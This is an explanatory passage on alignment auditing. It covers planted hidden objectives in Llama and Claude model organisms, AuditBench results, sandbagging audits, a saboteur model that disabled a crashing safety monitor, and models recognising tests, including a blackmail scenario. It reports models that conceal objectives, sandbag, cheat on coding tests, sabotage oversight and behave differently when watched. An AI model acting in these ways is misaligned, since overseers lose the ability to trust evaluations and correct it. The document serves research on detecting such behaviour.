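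The successful teams also had training data, which included the documents about reward models, so this result doesn't show that reading internals works better than questioning. Even the teams' sparse autoencoders were trained on those documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that in later experiments, AI auditors didn't succeed using sparse autoencoders trained without the documents.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B. In Marks's model, 1.2% of samples had revealed something about reward models when the model was made to write as the user, and 11.4% when it was made to continue a text about "the assistant". After the researchers trained the new model to conceal its objective, both techniques almost always failed. But one feature in a standard sparse autoencoder was active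 when the model exploited many different reward-model flaws, for example by adding needless decimal places or making unwanted film recommendations. However, the researchers knew what to look for, and in the original Llama the same feature responded mainly to technical text, such as chemistry. They didn't test whether an auditor without their knowledge would have recognized the feature's significance.

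### Auditing without the training data

In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an AI agent that played Marks's game with chat, interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data. It found the objective in 13% of investigations. The agent tended to stick to its first ideas, so the researchers ran many investigations in parallel and pooled the findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. The interpretability tools and the data search were both key to its success.

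In a real audit, the training data may not contain documents that reveal the model's objective, so Fraser-Taliente's team tested agents without access to that data. They gave some of the agents natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in English. Anthropic reports that these agents found the objective 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without the autoencoders, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, and the descriptions of its activations referred to known reward-model biases. The text used to train the autoencoder didn't include the invented documents, but the autoencoder began as a copy of the audited model, which had learned from them.

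This is good evidence that the descriptions can contain information that questioning misses, but the advantage depended on favourable choices. The researchers took activations from just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a relevant feature. Autoencoders trained on a later layer described individual habits but never mentioned reward models, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The scoring rules also accepted descriptions of the model's internals as proof of the objective. The researchers had added this rule because the old ones undervalued such evidence, but agents that could only chat couldn't benefit from it.

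Agents did well without the autoencoder when they could search the collection that contained the invented documents. They did worse when they could search all the training data. They seemed to assume that the problem came from a later stage of training, and spent most of their effort looking there.

### Fourteen behaviours in 56 models

AuditBench compares methods on many more models. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and arguing against AI regulation. They made four models for each behaviour, 56 in total. Each model learned its behaviour from either example conversations or documents describing it, and was then trained not to confess by one of two methods, one more effective than the other.

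The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. The table shows average results across all the models.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
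| Making the model write as the user, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three techniques without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Reports from an automated behavioural test | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

White-box tools helped only on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. The five white-box tools raised the average success rate on these models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with the stronger training. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool of any kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

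Questioning found more than reading internals, but the three best questioning techniques did not help the agent until a second model wrote varied prompts for it. Similar effort might improve the tools that read internals. The three questioning techniques also require more access than a chat window gives, because the auditor has to write part of the model's answer, start a user's turn for the model to complete, or remove the chat format.

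One planted behaviour shows why white-box access may not be enough. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic, and treated everyone else normally. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find this. When the agent made the model write as the user, the imaginary users kept claiming to work at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 investigations. Three of the five white-box tools read activations from 50 general prompts, which were unlikely to trigger the behaviour. Activations depend on the input, so an auditor who reads them still has to find an input that triggers the behaviour.

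White-box tools did better with the model that argued against AI regulation. In the easiest version, chat alone found this behaviour in 1 of 16 investigations. Sparse autoencoders raised this to 8, and an activation oracle, which answers questions about the model's activations, raised it to 14. Two of the helper-assisted techniques reached 15.

Agents also overlooked evidence that their tools had found. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that recognised the tests and returned the expected answers. Sparse autoencoder features pointed to competitive programming, but the agents asked general questions about code and missed the cheating. Steering models towards honesty made them confess to faults they didn't have, and the agents followed these false leads. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that how researchers set up a tool for the agent matters as much as the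 technique behind it, though the setup may matter less as agents become more capable.

### False alarms and open sabotage

Auditors also have to avoid accusing harmless models. Taylor's team, from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested this with sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test. The auditors received five models, three of them harmless but with odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. After 160 hours of work with transcripts, prompts and probes, they classified one of the five correctly. According to a summary of *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, the auditors were over 90% confident that each harmless model was sandbagging, but put the chance at only 25% for a model that was.

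The probes did better than the behavioural methods. They correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model across many tasks, although the odd habits also triggered them. When the auditors could also train the models, in a second phase, they classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the full ability of every sandbagging model. Since this training sometimes improved harmless models too, Taylor and colleagues consider it better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it.

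Anthropic's own release audits did better in a January 2026 test, but the sabotage in that test was overt. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. When a user asked one saboteur to fix a crashing safety monitor, it changed the code so that the monitor no longer detected anything. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who does the same job in real audits had two hours to judge the models from the results.

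The researcher classified all five correctly and gave each saboteur more than a 97% chance of being one. The agent's scores and overall reports singled out only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually noticed sabotage in individual conversations, but averaging the scores hid this because the harmless versions also misbehaved in many small ways. Reading behaviour carefully can therefore be enough when a model doesn't conceal its sabotage. Treutlein and colleagues warn that a saboteur that can recognise tests might behave well throughout an audit.

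### When a model recognises the test

Released models already recognise many tests, which partly explains why Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved so well in them. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model's representations of "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training. Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote down its suspicions, so people could read them, but the later Claude Opus 4.6 rarely did.

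In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which it could use as blackmail. In one run, Opus 4.6 chose not to, and it never mentioned a test in its written reasoning. But a natural language autoencoder produced descriptions of its activations such as "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If that description is right, the run is much weaker evidence of what the model would do to a real engineer.

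Nobody can directly observe whether a model suspects it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente's team made three comparisons in which any suspicion should have been stronger on one side, and checked whether descriptions of the model's activations showed the same difference. For each conversation, they described the activations at 50 random points in the text the model had written, and counted the conversation as showing suspicion if any description referred to a test.

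1. They compared tests with real use. The descriptions indicated suspicion in 16% of conversations from a test of destructive coding, although the model never mentioned it, and on 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark. In ordinary conversations with users, the figure was below 1%.
2. They added a direction associated with being tested to the model's activations, or subtracted it. On all six sets of tests, adding it raised the rate and subtracting it lowered the rate.
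3. They rewrote test prompts to sound more natural. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry problem became a message from someone trying to identify a compound made in the lab. On all 11 sets of tests the rate fell or stayed the same, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

Each result has another possible explanation. Tests have a recognisable format, so the autoencoder might be describing the format even if the model draws no conclusion from it. Rewriting a prompt changes the format too. The steering result shows that the autoencoder can detect a direction researchers have added, but doesn't prove that the direction was active before. Together, the results are good evidence that the descriptions track something related to being tested. The percentages mean less, because they depend on how many points the researchers sample. On the blackmail test, the descriptions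 showed suspicion less often than the model's own writing did.

If the researchers had asked the model afterwards whether it had been in a test, it might have reread the conversation and noticed clues it had missed the first time. Its answer would also have been useful only if the model was honest.

Recognising tests seems to have changed Claude Opus 4.6's behaviour somewhat. When Anthropic suppressed the model's representations of being tested, some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased modestly, according to the company's report, which the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. So the ordinary tests had made the model look a little better than it was. Mowshowitz had argued in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that recognising tests probably wasn't the main reason for Sonnet 4.5's good results, because it had also improved in situations it couldn't have told apart from real use.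 For the later Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic again found that internal representations largely separated tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

### Would two methods make the same mistake?

The methods establish different things and fail for different reasons.

| Method | What it can establish | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning | What the model will disclose, which someone can then check | The model has learned not to confess, or confesses to something false |
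| Behavioural tests | That a behaviour occurs | Nobody tries the right situation, or the model recognises the test |
| Probes and sparse autoencoders | That certain information is present in the activations | Something harmless triggers the signal, or no feature matches the problem |
| Natural language autoencoders | Which explanations are worth investigating | The descriptions contain false details, or cover the wrong layer |
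| Searching the training data | Where a behaviour may have come from | No particular documents caused it, or the auditor looks in the wrong place |

Agreement between two methods is strong evidence only if they are unlikely to make the same mistake. In another of Fraser-Taliente's cases, Opus 4.6 had to run code to solve a sum whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, which could have been deliberate deception. A natural language autoencoder's descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool. An attribution graph, which traces how features influence an answer, also showed that this earlier result influenced the answer more than the tool's did. Natural language autoencoders tend to err by inventing details and attribution graphs by leaving things out, so the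 two were unlikely to support the same false explanation.

In the sandbagging game, by contrast, the harmless models had odd habits that both made their transcripts look suspicious and triggered the probes, so agreement between the two methods could mislead the auditors.

Independence matters even more when every method finds nothing. Suppose two methods each miss half of all hidden objectives. If their failures are independent, both will miss a quarter. But suppose half of the objectives are easy to find and half are hard, and each method misses 10% of the easy ones and 90% of the hard ones. Each still misses half overall, but the share that both miss is

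$$\tfrac12 \times 0.1^2 + \tfrac12 \times 0.9^2 = 0.41.$$

If there was a 10% chance of a hidden objective before the audit, and the methods never raise false alarms, then finding nothing lowers that chance to 4.4%. If the methods failed independently of each other, it would be 2.7%.

AuditBench suggests that real failures overlap in this way, since nearly every tool did poorly on the hardest group of models, but the overlap isn't complete. The agent found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations with chat alone, but in only 37 with reports from the automated behavioural test. With those reports, it found a habit of deferring to users who are wrong in 41 investigations, up from 17 with chat alone. Using several methods is therefore worthwhile, but developers shouldn't multiply the methods' failure rates as if they were independent.

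### What should deployment require?

Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Open-Box Fallacy* that understanding a model's internals is valuable evidence but should not decide whether the model may be deployed. A hospital lets a surgeon operate without having a theory of the surgeon's brain. It relies on exams, supervised practice, records of results, legal liability and the power to withdraw a licence.

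They also point out that a model's ability can vary sharply between similar tasks. In one experiment, AI improved consultants' work on many tasks, but on a harder one it made them 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. Permission should therefore apply to a particular use of a model. Konrad and colleagues propose six conditions: a defined area of use, outputs that someone independent can check, monitoring after release, a named party who is responsible, a way for affected people to appeal, and a procedure for withdrawing the system. Each condition $v_i$ scores 1 if the deployer has met and documented it and 0 if not, and the overall score is the lowest of the six:

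$$\mathrm{VC}_{\min} = \min(v_1, \dots, v_6).$$

Excellent monitoring can't make up for the lack of an appeal process. The authorities may consider a system that scores 1, but they don't have to approve it.

One argument against relying on a model's internals is weaker than it looks. It is based on a medical study in which researchers could detect hazards in a model's internal representations much better than the model's answers reflected them, a gap of 53 points. This shows that detecting a problem doesn't fix it. But an auditor wants to detect problems, and in this case the internals contained warnings that the answers left out.

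A more serious objection is that a model might recognise tests and behave well only during them, which would produce the same test results as a trustworthy model. Konrad and colleagues grant that behavioural evidence is not sufficient, and cite a study in which Gemini 2.5 Pro could often tell test transcripts from real ones. Given one of each, it would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. They propose using several kinds of evidence and monitoring the system after release, when its behaviour has real consequences.

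That works if failures are visible and people can recover from them. If a model that sorts insurance claims starts treating customers unfairly, a regulator can find the pattern and withdraw the model. Withdrawal comes too late if an AI agent with access to a power grid behaves well for a year and then causes a disaster. A surgeon can't do that much damage in one operation, so the comparison with medical licensing is weakest for the systems that could do the most damage. Monitoring is also often missing. Konrad and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of documents for AI medical devices approved in the United States included a plan to study performance after release.

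Requiring developers to explain a whole model would currently amount to a ban, since nobody can do it. But a regulator could require specific internal checks without treating the results as decisive. For a powerful agent, developers might have to measure whether it recognises their safety tests, suppress the relevant representations and report how its behaviour changes. Passing wouldn't prove the agent is safe, because the checks could miss something, but a large change in behaviour would be a good reason not to deploy it.
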